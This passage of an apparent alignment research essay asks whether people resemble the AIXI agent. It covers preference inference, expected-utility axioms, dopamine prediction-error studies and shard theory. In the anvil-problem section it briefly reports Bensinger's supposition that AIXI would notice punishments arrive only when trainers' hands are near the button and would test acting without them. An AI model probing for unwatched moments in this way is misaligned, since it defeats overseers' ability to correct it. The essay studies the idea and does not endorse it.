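For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would give. For the other goal, it sends the agent to the fourth cell, one step from the right end, and gives half credit for the middle. That is sensible if "third cell" meant "next to the right end", but the agent should be in the middle if it meant "two steps from the left end". We can't tell from the old model which was meant, because both descriptions fit the same cell in a corridor of four.

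De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states and becomes impractical when the list is long. Even in the corridor example, the program often found an inferior map. The method also assumes that the old and new models have a similar structure, which is reasonable for two corridors but much riskier for atoms and quantum fields. And it needs both models written out state by state, so it can't be applied to AIXI's opaque programs.

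De Blanc ended by noting that people go through ontological crises too, and he suggested that researchers find out how people resolve them. Turner made the same suggestion eleven years later.

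## In what sense could a person be an AIXI-like agent?

When bmk told Turner that people fit the AIXI formalism, neither of them defined "fit". The claim could mean at least four things:

- There is some utility function that the person's behaviour maximises.
- The person makes roughly the choices that AIXI would make.
- The person's brain has parts that do what the parts of AIXI do.
- The person comes to value things in the way that AIXI comes to have its goal.

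These can come apart. A thermostat's behaviour maximises some utility function, but nobody thinks a thermostat considers every computable explanation of its surroundings.

### Behaviour that maximises something

A person's policy is a list of what they would do after every possible history of actions and percepts. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the person's actions all follow this policy, and 0 to every other history. The person is certain to score 1, which is the maximum, so their behaviour is optimal whatever they believe. It would still be optimal if AIXI's universal prior replaced their beliefs.

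*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) uses almost the same construction, and also shows that behaviour that looks inconsistent can prove consistent when the outcomes are described carefully. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. They are back where they started, but three pence poorer. But they may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Those preferences are consistent, so this person may be maximising expected utility too.

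The claim is empty because a utility function built from a person's policy only restates that policy. Nobody could use it to predict what the person will do tomorrow without already knowing what they will do.

The claim is more informative if the utility function must be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. For example, from the short description "she wants diamonds", we can predict that she will save money, compare jewellers and search the house if her diamond ring goes missing. She might do none of these, so the description could be false. Bales argues that some such constraint is necessary and must come from real knowledge of the agent. The agent's beliefs must also be constrained, because odd enough beliefs can make almost any action look sensible. AIXI constrains beliefs through its prior.

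Simple descriptions of what people want can be very useful for predicting outcomes. In the comments on Charlie Steiner's *Humans aren't agents*, a commenter said that anyone can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent, without being able to predict his moves. They only need to know that he wants to win and plays well. A purely mechanical model of Kasparov would have to work out his moves, which takes chess skill like his.

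Steiner doubts, however, that there is a single correct description. A thermostat may seem to want the whole house at a set temperature. If someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat makes no attempt to unblock them, and now it seems to want only the downstairs at that temperature. The description has to become more concrete to cover more environments, until it describes voltages and no longer mentions wants. Steiner applies this to himself. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, he acts like someone who wants tasty food, and if someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would act like someone who wants more heroin.

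One commenter objected that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. The reply was that introspection produces sentences more readily than a utility function over states of the universe. Under Steiner's argument, "she wants diamonds" can still be a useful description in some range of circumstances. But the argument gives no reason to think it would hold in all circumstances, as a utility function for AIXI must.

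### The man who refuses cake

Even within one set of circumstances, simplicity may not identify what a person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, so further observation would not help. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function is a table of how good each action is for the person in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas AIXI's reward is a percept. The planner turns that table into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy.

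Suppose a man always refuses cake. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| | Reward for refusing | Reward for taking | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational and averse to cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational and keen on cake | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent and following habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and refuses |

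All three predict his behaviour perfectly, but each implies something different about what would be good for him. A helper who thought he was averse to cake would keep it out of the house, and one who thought he was keen on it would urge him to eat it. His friends would probably reject all three. They might say he loves cake, wants to lose weight, and exaggerates how much harm a single slice would do.

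If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, there is a compatible reward function on which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

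The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but the three pairs in the table are almost equally simple. Mindermann and Armstrong's measure of simplicity, which is close to AIXI's, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes K bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the man's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the pairs in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If those instructions take at most c bits, then each pair in the table takes at most K + c bits. No compatible pair takes fewer than K, so all three are within c bits of the simplest.

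A similar trick reverses the preferences in any account of a person. If we multiply the friends' reward function by −1 and replace their planner with one that first multiplies its input by −1, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new pair describes a man who hates cake, wants to put on weight, and works against his own interests in nearly everything he does. It is at most c bits longer or shorter than the friends' account.

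These results hold only if c is small, which depends on the programming language. The theorem fails in a language that represents the friends' account by the single symbol 0. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. AIXI has the same problem.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the friends' account is more complex than the ones in the table, so a search for the simplest pair would miss it. They support this with evidence that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what a person wants would have to quantify every such effect. People's judgements of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures,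 and their reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

A critic objected online that the man's policy is complicated too, not just his friends' account of it. If he refuses cake because he loves it, worries about his weight and exaggerates the harm, then a program that encodes all this might be the shortest one that generates his behaviour. The pairs in the table would then all be longer, and under AIXI's weighting even a small difference in length matters. The critic added that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. One could instead propose an empty start and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

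Armstrong answered that physicists only have to predict events. The equivalent for a person is learning the policy, and he agreed that simplicity helps with that. Splitting the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. The friends' account also implies how far each of the man's choices falls short of his own interests, which the policy alone does not include. The account should therefore need more bits, unless some simple rule extracts this information from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule. This makes the conjecture plausible, though the failure to find a rule is weak evidence that none exists.

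Another reply was that people talk about their wants. The man may say that he would love a slice. But talking is also behaviour, and it is evidence of his wants only if an observer assumes that he is usually honest and knows what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative. They think people must share some of them, because people often agree in their judgements of one another. So finding a short function that predicts a person's behaviour is not enough to show that the person maximises a utility function, because the function might be the reverse of what the person wants.

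### Choices close to AIXI's

AIXI maximises expected reward, so anyone who chose roughly as AIXI does would have to maximise expected utility, at least roughly. An agent does this, or behaves as if it did, when its preferences meet four conditions that Bales sets out:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
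- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both options carry the same added chance of some third outcome.

People violate independence in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a standard version, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(£1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million), and the second requires it to be less. Mindermann and Armstrong report that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that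 people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

A defender of expected utility could reply that the outcomes differ, because winning nothing feels worse to someone who has just turned down a guaranteed million. That may be true, but each adjustment of this kind makes the utility function more like a description of the behaviour.

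Bales, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, notes that many other animals apparently meet these conditions better than people do. This may be because people have more detailed preferences about a more detailed picture of the world, so their preferences can conflict in more ways. If consistency were enough to resemble AIXI, some animals would resemble it more closely than people do.

According to one argument, inconsistent preferences should not last. Suppose the person with the apple always prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. A trader could charge them a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. Competent agents should not lose out like this, so whatever makes agents competent should also make them maximise expected utility. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky developed arguments of this type about advanced AI. Bales builds a precise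 version and rejects it.

His first objection is that nobody has found a trap of this kind for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but the agent gets some safety for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed.

He also doubts that avoiding such traps is worth much. The trader has to know about the circular preference, want to exploit it and have the fruit to sell. In practice people exploit one another through fraud, force, economic power and better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also takes effort that could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market.

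Majority voting can give a company board circular preferences, even if each member's preferences are consistent. On a three-member board, for example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Many boards decide by majority vote despite facing fierce competition, so either circular preferences do little harm or voting has advantages that make up for it.

Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation may push an AI towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. People face the same trade-off, so we should expect them to be roughly consistent in familiar situations and less so elsewhere. Consistency wouldn't be enough to make their choices like AIXI's, because a person could meet all four conditions and still hold beliefs that have almost no weight in AIXI's prior.

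### AIXI's parts in a brain

No computer can run AIXI, but as far as anyone knows, a powerful enough one could simulate a brain to any desired accuracy. A brain therefore can't contain AIXI's parts, so calling a person AIXI-like has to mean that their brain contains approximations of those parts.

In a strict sense, something approximates AIXI if it would get closer to AIXI with more resources. MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that learned noughts and crosses, nearly meets this definition because its makers can give it more samples and a larger class of predictors. Nobody has shown that more neurons or time would similarly move a person's choices towards AIXI's.

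In a looser sense, an agent approximates AIXI if it has separate processes for predicting outcomes, scoring them and choosing an action. Brains may well work this way. But ordinary chess programs do too, and their programmers can easily define checkmate in code. Having these separate processes therefore doesn't show that people face AIXI's difficulties with goals.

A person with limited computing power could also calculate exactly as AIXI does, but with a simpler picture of the world, and so choose quite differently from AIXI. Bales discusses an argument that maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent whose picture of the world is very detailed. An agent can avoid this problem by using a coarser picture, with fewer possible states and actions.

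In an old forum thread about the comparison, one participant suggested that human biases might come from poor priors or badly weighted models inside a finite version of AIXI. Some might, but unless someone specifies those priors in advance, the suggestion can accommodate any bias psychologists discover.

AIXI's reward is the hardest part to find in a brain. The critic of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem expected that a mature theory of the brain would describe many interacting components, and that people would then have to argue about which ones an AI should respect and which it should improve on. If so, no single part of a brain corresponds to $r_k$. Wyeth and Hutter may have meant something similar in their footnote about human cognition, but they give no evidence there.

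Wyeth and Hutter's wider class of goals also makes it too easy to fit a person's behavior. Suppose a utility function gives a history ½ if the person's first action follows that person's policy, another ¼ if the second does, and so on. This function is continuous, as Wyeth and Hutter require, so for every person their class contains a goal that fits perfectly but is useless as a description.

### The anvil problem

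AIXI's thinking happens outside the world it thinks about. Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI*, an imaginary dialogue with a defender of the model, contrasts this with how people see themselves. Bensinger regards himself as one mind among many, so when he sees other people die, take drugs or suffer brain damage, he draws conclusions about a class of minds that includes his own. AIXI cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. Bensinger argues that AIXItl has the same limitation, since it is far larger than any hypothesis it can consider. Either agent might therefore drop an anvil on its own head without expecting its thinking to stop.

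AIXI's preference for short programs adds to the problem. For any program that predicts everything the agent has seen so far and then an endless "death" signal, there is always a shorter one that predicts the same past and then more of the same kind of experience. AIXI therefore expects to survive until it directly experiences dying, when it is too late to learn.

Several commenters thought that people make this mistake too. One parent wrote that, without supervision, it would have maimed or killed their children long ago. Another commenter saw belief in an afterlife as an adult version of it. Bensinger had considered this, and mentions people who think that partial brain damage harms the mind while complete destruction frees it. He also partly agrees with the defender in *The Problem with AIXI*, who says that people, too, struggle to predict the effects of untried changes to themselves.

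These examples suggest that people often start with something like AIXI's view of themselves, or fall back into it, but they don't show that people can't leave it. A child can learn what anvils do by watching one land on something else, and someone who believes in an afterlife can understand what it would mean to be wrong.

The contrast with AIXI may still be overstated. Another commenter pointed out that the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing output could represent death. Pain also keeps most people from doing things that would kill them, even if they don't know what a brain is, and a designer could give AIXI something similar. Bensinger replies that AIXI would notice that punishments come only when its trainers' hands are near the punishment button, and would test what happens without the hands.

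One participant had asked Hutter about the problem and reported that he thought it wouldn't matter in practice. He expected the agent to see its own hand through its camera and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. But that part is the agent's brain, which the anvil would destroy.

### Where the goal comes from

AIXI's formula contains a goal from the start. To make an AIXI-like agent want diamonds, a designer would have to add a procedure that searches the agent's learned programs for diamonds, as in Turner's example of the agent with 50 hypotheses. bmk claims that human caring corresponds to this search. In this account, a person learns a model of the world that includes a concept of diamond, and a crude method succeeds in finding that concept and attaching value to it.

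bmk did not think that the search is always easy. In bmk's view, ontology identification could be trivial or extremely hard, depending on the circumstances, and people are a case where it is easy. bmk also held that people generally rely on the crudest solution that works often enough. Turner asked how bmk knew that.

Turner mainly objected that nothing in people seems to perform the search. He doubted that even bmk believed the human genome specifies circuits that scan the brain for thoughts about diamonds and reward them. Without such circuits, he argued, a person who cares about diamonds doesn't correspond to the AIXI case at all. He was also unsure whether bmk thought other human motivations worked this way.

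This is a strong objection to the literal version of bmk's claim. It isn't obvious why humans would have evolved a diamond detector. An inborn detector for sweet food or pain is much more plausible, so the search might describe only some of the things people value.

bmk could also have meant something weaker, that the diamond concept in a human brain is easy to find, whatever does the finding. Turner's point about the genome doesn't touch that version. But it describes how difficult a search would be, and a person might never have needed one. If the concept and the caring developed together, there was no finished model to search. People would then be outside the problem that AIXI's designers face, and calling them its easy case would be a mistake. A jeweller who loves diamonds would behave the same way in either case, so the evidence has to come from how she came to love them.

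## How do people come to value things?

The best-tested account is that people learn what to value from reward. The brain predicts rewards, and when an outcome is better than predicted, whatever led up to it becomes more attractive. Neuroscientists have tested this account for three decades, mostly with juice, sugar water and tones in monkeys, rats and mice. Alignment researchers have extended it to explain why people value friends, dogs and diamonds, but there is much less evidence for this.

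### Prediction errors

The standard version of the account uses temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s from earlier work on how animals learn. The learner keeps an estimate of the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. As it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates a prediction error:

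$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{present})$$

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value of a situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(present). This fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a bell always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, and nothing follows the juice. The bell starts with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

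| Trial | Bell's value before | Prediction error | Bell's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The errors shrink as the juice becomes less surprising. If no juice came on the fourth trial, the error would be 0 − 0.875, and the bell's value would fall to about 0.44.

Value can also spread to things that never come directly before a reward. Suppose that after the third trial, a lamp lights up before the bell, and γ is 0.9. No juice arrives between the lamp and the bell, but the bell puts the learner in a situation worth 0.875. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, so the lamp's value rises to about 0.39.

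The rule explains an old puzzle about conditioning, called blocking. If food always follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If experimenters then add a sound to the light, and food follows the pair, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. This shows that animals don't simply link any two things that occur close together. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error left for the rat to learn from.

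### The dopamine recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected this rule to the brain. They reviewed recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and learn. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on.

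Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The formula fits all of this. Unexpected juice gives a positive error, expected juice gives none, and missing juice gives a negative one. The light also gives a positive error, because nothing predicts when it will come on and its arrival raises the estimate of future reward.

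Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways. They fired a similar burst for a morsel of apple and for juice, but not for a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth. The signal therefore seemed to carry information about how much better things had gone than expected, but very little about what had happened. The neurons also responded to new and attention-grabbing stimuli the first few times these were presented, which the formula does not obviously explain.

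Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a more direct test on rats. In a blocking experiment, Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on the dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the cue they would normally have ignored, as if the reward had surprised them. Other experimenters briefly silenced the neurons, which had the same effect as a missing reward. These results are strong evidence that the dopamine signal causes learning.

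These experiments are weaker evidence about the dopamine signal's lasting effects on the brain. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that most experiments of this kind inferred an animal's values from its behaviour and did not look for them in the neurons that receive the dopamine. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that dopamine may prompt an action directly as well as teach, so behaviour can be a misleading guide to what the animal has learned to value.

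### Trouble for the simple version

Experimenters have found the prediction-error pattern in several species and with several recording methods. But Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new framework that will either greatly improve the standard theory or replace it. Costa, who led one of the experiments that challenge the standard theory, has a stake in the question.

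One challenge is determining the learning rate, which was set arbitrarily to 0.5 in the bell example. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that in mice, the learning rate rises roughly in proportion to the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a short tone before getting a drop of sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 pairings before they began to lick in anticipation, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about 9. Since the second group's pairings were ten times further apart, both groups took about the same total time to learn.

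Groups with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds also differed about tenfold, needing 176 and 17 pairings respectively. Dopamine release at the tone followed the same rule, and mice learning about electric shocks showed a similar effect. The standard theory treats each pairing as a separate chance to learn, so fifty pairings an hour should teach more than six. Making the learning rate proportional to the gap could fit the theory to these results, but it would not explain them.

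Burke and colleagues explain the result with a rival model called ANCCR, which several of them helped propose in 2022. In ANCCR, a reward triggers learning about what usually comes before it, whereas learning in the bell example runs forward from the bell to the juice. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), the memory of possible causes fades more slowly in this model when rewards are further apart, and dopamine signals that one event causes another.

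Qian and colleagues designed a task to test whether animals learn by looking forward from cues to rewards or back from rewards to cues. They weakened an animal's association between a cue and a reward by giving it extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the association more than those that followed a different cue, and they took this as evidence for looking forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that cues for the same reward can merge in the animal's mind. If they do, a reward that follows any of them helps to protect the original association. This reply is reasonable, but it makes ANCCR harder to refute.

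Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that the signal is only about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo et al., 2025) measured dopamine in rats learning to predict neutral cues. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors even though no reward was at stake. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) describes another dopamine signal that reflects errors in predicting actions. The formula above cannot produce either result, because every term in it is about reward.

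The timing of dopamine activity is another difficulty for the reward prediction error theory. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the prediction error should be about zero. Theorists can account for this by changing how they assume value rises near a goal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that the climb depends on the time between trials, which ANCCR explains more naturally. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) object that earlier models assumed a ready-made set of timers for each stimulus, and propose that the brain has to learn the timing too.

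The rival theories differ over what dopamine signals and when learning happens, but they are all consistent with the claim that rewards change how an animal later responds to the things that came before the rewards. The argument about people depends mainly on that claim.

### What genes can specify

Animals like juice from birth, so the experiments can take its value for granted, but the value people place on dogs and diamonds needs explaining. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution is very unlikely to have built in a liking for dogs through genes that specify a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about dogs.

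Turner compares the genome to a designer who wants an AI to value trees but can't know, before training, where in the network the concept of a tree will form. Similarly, a child's concept of death forms after birth and at no predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes us afraid. He says genes also can't detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or wireheading.

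Genes can connect circuits to the sense organs because the nerves from those organs are in predictable places. Genes could therefore specify a detector for sweetness, or a crude detector for cute faces connected to cells in the retina. Pain is consistent with Turner's account for the same reason.

Turner also argues against the possibility that an innate circuit finds concepts by looking in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. He points out that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains, so a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. This is a good argument against one kind of detector, but a different kind might still work. Turner gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some such workaround, raised his estimate to about 8% after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo,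 and later lowered it to 3%. These estimates are judgements of plausibility, not experimental results.

According to a commenter on Turner's essay, researchers have moved away from the idea that fear of snakes, an apparent counterexample, is inborn. On the newer view, people have an innate bias to attend visually to snake-like shapes, which doesn't require a concept of a snake, and this bias makes it easier to learn to fear snakes than most other things.

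Imprinting is a harder case. A newly hatched chick follows its mother, and later learns to recognise her in particular. Another commenter suggested that an innate circuit detects something large that moves nearby. For a short period after hatching, this is nearly always the mother, so the circuit can guide the chick until a learned concept of her takes over. The circuit can also go wrong, so that the chick follows a human or a glider. The commenter thought that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy might develop in similar ways.

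Turner replied that such circuits still respond only to the senses, so they don't contradict him. That is true, but if crude signals reliably lead to the right concept in a normal childhood, genes can still influence what people value without referring to it directly. The disagreement is then about how many such signals exist and how well they work.

Some older brain circuits are fixed points too, like the sense organs. Another commenter pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, the outer layer of the brain where much learning takes place. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict the states of these older circuits, so a concept such as "armed stranger" is connected to fear as soon as it forms. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that the connection extended to abstract ideas.

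*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to argue against shard theory, Pope and Turner's wider account of values. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in personality traits to genetic differences, and political attitudes are also partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although genes surely don't contain mathematics. Genes could instead affect how quickly some region of the brain learns or how its neurons first connect.

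That answer rebuts the claim that heritable attitudes must be innate. Heritability measures how closely differences between people track differences in their genes, but it doesn't show the mechanism. The twin studies are, however, evidence against any theory on which a person's values depend only on the rewards they received. Two children with different genes might learn different things from the same rewards.

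One commenter on the critique guessed that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. This suggests a reasonable middle position, in which people have many innate drives but far fewer than the things they come to want.

### From a crude signal to a dog

Suppose Turner is right and the innate signal responds only to something crude, such as a soft, warm touch. A child could still come to value dogs through credit assignment, the process that determines which of a learner's earlier states, thoughts or acts are strengthened after a reward.

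In the model that Schultz and colleagues describe, each cue has a weight, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the cues present. After each experience, the weight of each cue present changes by the learning rate times the prediction error. Here, the cues include concepts from the child's world model, which the brain has built by learning to predict what comes next. The table follows three cues through four experiences, with a learning rate of 0.25 and a touch reward worth 1.

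| Experience | Reward | Error | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "brown" | Weight of "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes a brown dog in the garden | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strokes a black dog indoors | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plays in the garden, no dog | 0 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Sees a brown sofa indoors | 0 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If the same four experiences happen again, the weights become about 0.61, 0.18 and 0.18. After many repetitions they approach 1, 0 and 0. "Dog" ends up with all the value because it is the only concept present in every rewarded experience and absent from the others.

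The child's concept of dogs gained value because it was active at the right moments. The innate circuit contained no information about dogs, and nothing had to search the child's brain for the concept. People might in this way avoid the problem that the designers of a diamond-making AIXI couldn't solve, which was to find the diamonds in a finished model that they couldn't read.

The table leaves out "soft fur", which is also present whenever the child strokes a dog. As Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued about artificial agents, such evidence can't distinguish the thing people meant to reward from the signal itself. Timing may help separate "dog" from "soft fur", because Schultz and colleagues predict that the dopamine response moves to the earliest reliable cue, and a child often hears the dog before touching it. If "dog" already predicts the reward, little prediction error is left to strengthen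 "soft fur", as in blocking. But if the child learns about soft things first, "soft fur" should block "dog" instead, and many toddlers do seem to care more about a blanket than a dog.

The rule also doesn't explain why the value lasts. If the child stops getting reward from the dog, the weight should fall, just as the bell's value fell when no juice came. Yet people keep loving dogs that are old and bad-tempered, or dead. Either other rewards maintain the value, or the dog has become rewarding in itself. Pope and Turner mention the second possibility but don't develop it. Experiments with tones and juice support the learning rule well, but its extension to children and dogs is merely plausible.

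### Where people differ from AIXI

AIXI also receives rewards, but it uses past rewards only as evidence about its environment. It plans to maximize future reward and values nothing else.

Suppose the learner from the bell example sees someone disconnect the juice supply. AIXI would immediately stop expecting juice after the bell. Under the simple learning rule, the bell would still be worth 0.875. Its value would fall to 0.44 only after the bell rang once without juice, and to 0.22 after the second time.

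Animal brains seem to work out some values from a model of the world, much as AIXI does, and to store others, which AIXI doesn't do. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when experimenters make a particular reward less desirable, the dopamine response to it falls immediately, without new trial-and-error learning. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine in their rats also reflected a value the rats had inferred from how the cues were related.

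A defender of bmk's view could reply that stored values are only shortcuts. In the formula, V is an estimate of future reward, so a creature whose estimates were perfect would choose actions much as a reward maximiser does. So we can't conclude from the formula that anyone cares about dogs for their own sake. Caring about them in that way would require learned values to become goals that the person plans around even when the plans bring less reward, as shard theory claims they do.

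### Shard theory

Pope and Turner set out shard theory in an online essay in September 2022. They make three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of the local connections in the cortex start out roughly random, so the cortex has to learn its concepts.
- The brain learns a world model by predicting what it will experience next.
- Innate circuits produce reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

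They describe these assumptions as fairly mainstream. They define a value as any influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, and a shard as a group of such influences that grew out of similar rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a shard for friendship.

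Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes apple juice. At first she learns only to reach for a juice pouch she can see. Later, her world model includes juice behind her. She happens to turn around, sees the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens turning around when there is juice behind her. Once she can plan, her juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans she expects to end in drinking juice. Pope and Turner call this influence "bidding", although most shards in their account are no more like agents than a thermostat.

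Pope and Turner argue that the baby's shard favours juice rather than reward because the idea of juice was part of the thinking that got her the juice, and the idea of a reward circuit wasn't. As an adult, she may learn that an electrode in her brain could produce the same reward. Her juice shard would weigh against getting the electrode, because she would then drink less juice. Pope and Turner accept that people can also come to value pleasure itself. Finding out how people actually choose in such cases takes experiments.

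The theory accounts for some everyday inconsistencies. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a distant one. On Pope and Turner's account, the influences that favour helping grew mostly from face-to-face rewards, so they are strongest face to face. Similarly, someone on a diet may avoid the aisle with the sweets because seeing them makes the desire for them much stronger. An agent with a single fixed utility function would have no reason to avoid the aisle, since it could simply decide whether to buy any.

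Shard theory's explanations are easy to construct after the fact, because almost any habit could have some reward in its past. Pope and Turner respond to this objection with a made-up claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. They say the theory can't explain this, because no plausible history of rewards would teach people to react that way. But the example shows only that the theory doesn't predict something nobody believed.

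A reader of the essay suggested a better test. If a shard for trusting promises grows from kept promises, people who grew up with reliable adults should be more willing to wait for a larger payment. Some psychologists give a similar explanation for why some children wait for a second marshmallow. But many other theories would predict the same thing, including the theory that these people have sensibly concluded that promises are reliable.

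Pope and Turner acknowledge cases that don't fit their theory. They found an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. When a reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know, then offered some guesses.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on context. For example, someone persuaded by an argument to stop eating meat may stop at home, in restaurants and at parties all at once. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their essay doesn't cover the values people acquire by imitation and moral reasoning.

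Another critic wrote that most of what is true in shard theory was already in the scientific literature under other names. This criticism has some merit. One admiring reader noticed that the account of bidding closely resembles how neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a primitive fish whose brain regions compete to control its muscles. The resemblance supports the idea that brains choose between competing impulses, but not the claim that reward builds human values such as friendship. Nobody has yet tested that claim directly in people.

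### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, divides the brain into two parts. The learning part builds the world model and has all the abstract concepts. The steering part is innate and supplies the rewards. Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that much of the brain has no built-in concepts, and they cite him for a stronger version of their first assumption.

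His account gives imagination a larger role. As a commenter on Turner's essay summarised it, the learning part of the brain generates a plan and predicts what carrying it out would be like. The steering part can't interpret the plan, but it can respond to certain predicted sensations, such as a taste or a smell. If these are attractive, it rewards the thought, and the person thinks more along the same lines. A thirsty person can therefore feel drawn to a plan for getting juice before acting on it.

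On this account, people are somewhat more like AIXI than they are in shard theory, because predicted reward helps to select their plans. But AIXI adds up the reward signal over its whole future, whereas the steering part reacts to a thought when the person has it. A plan might therefore be unattractive to think about now even if it would produce enormous reward later.

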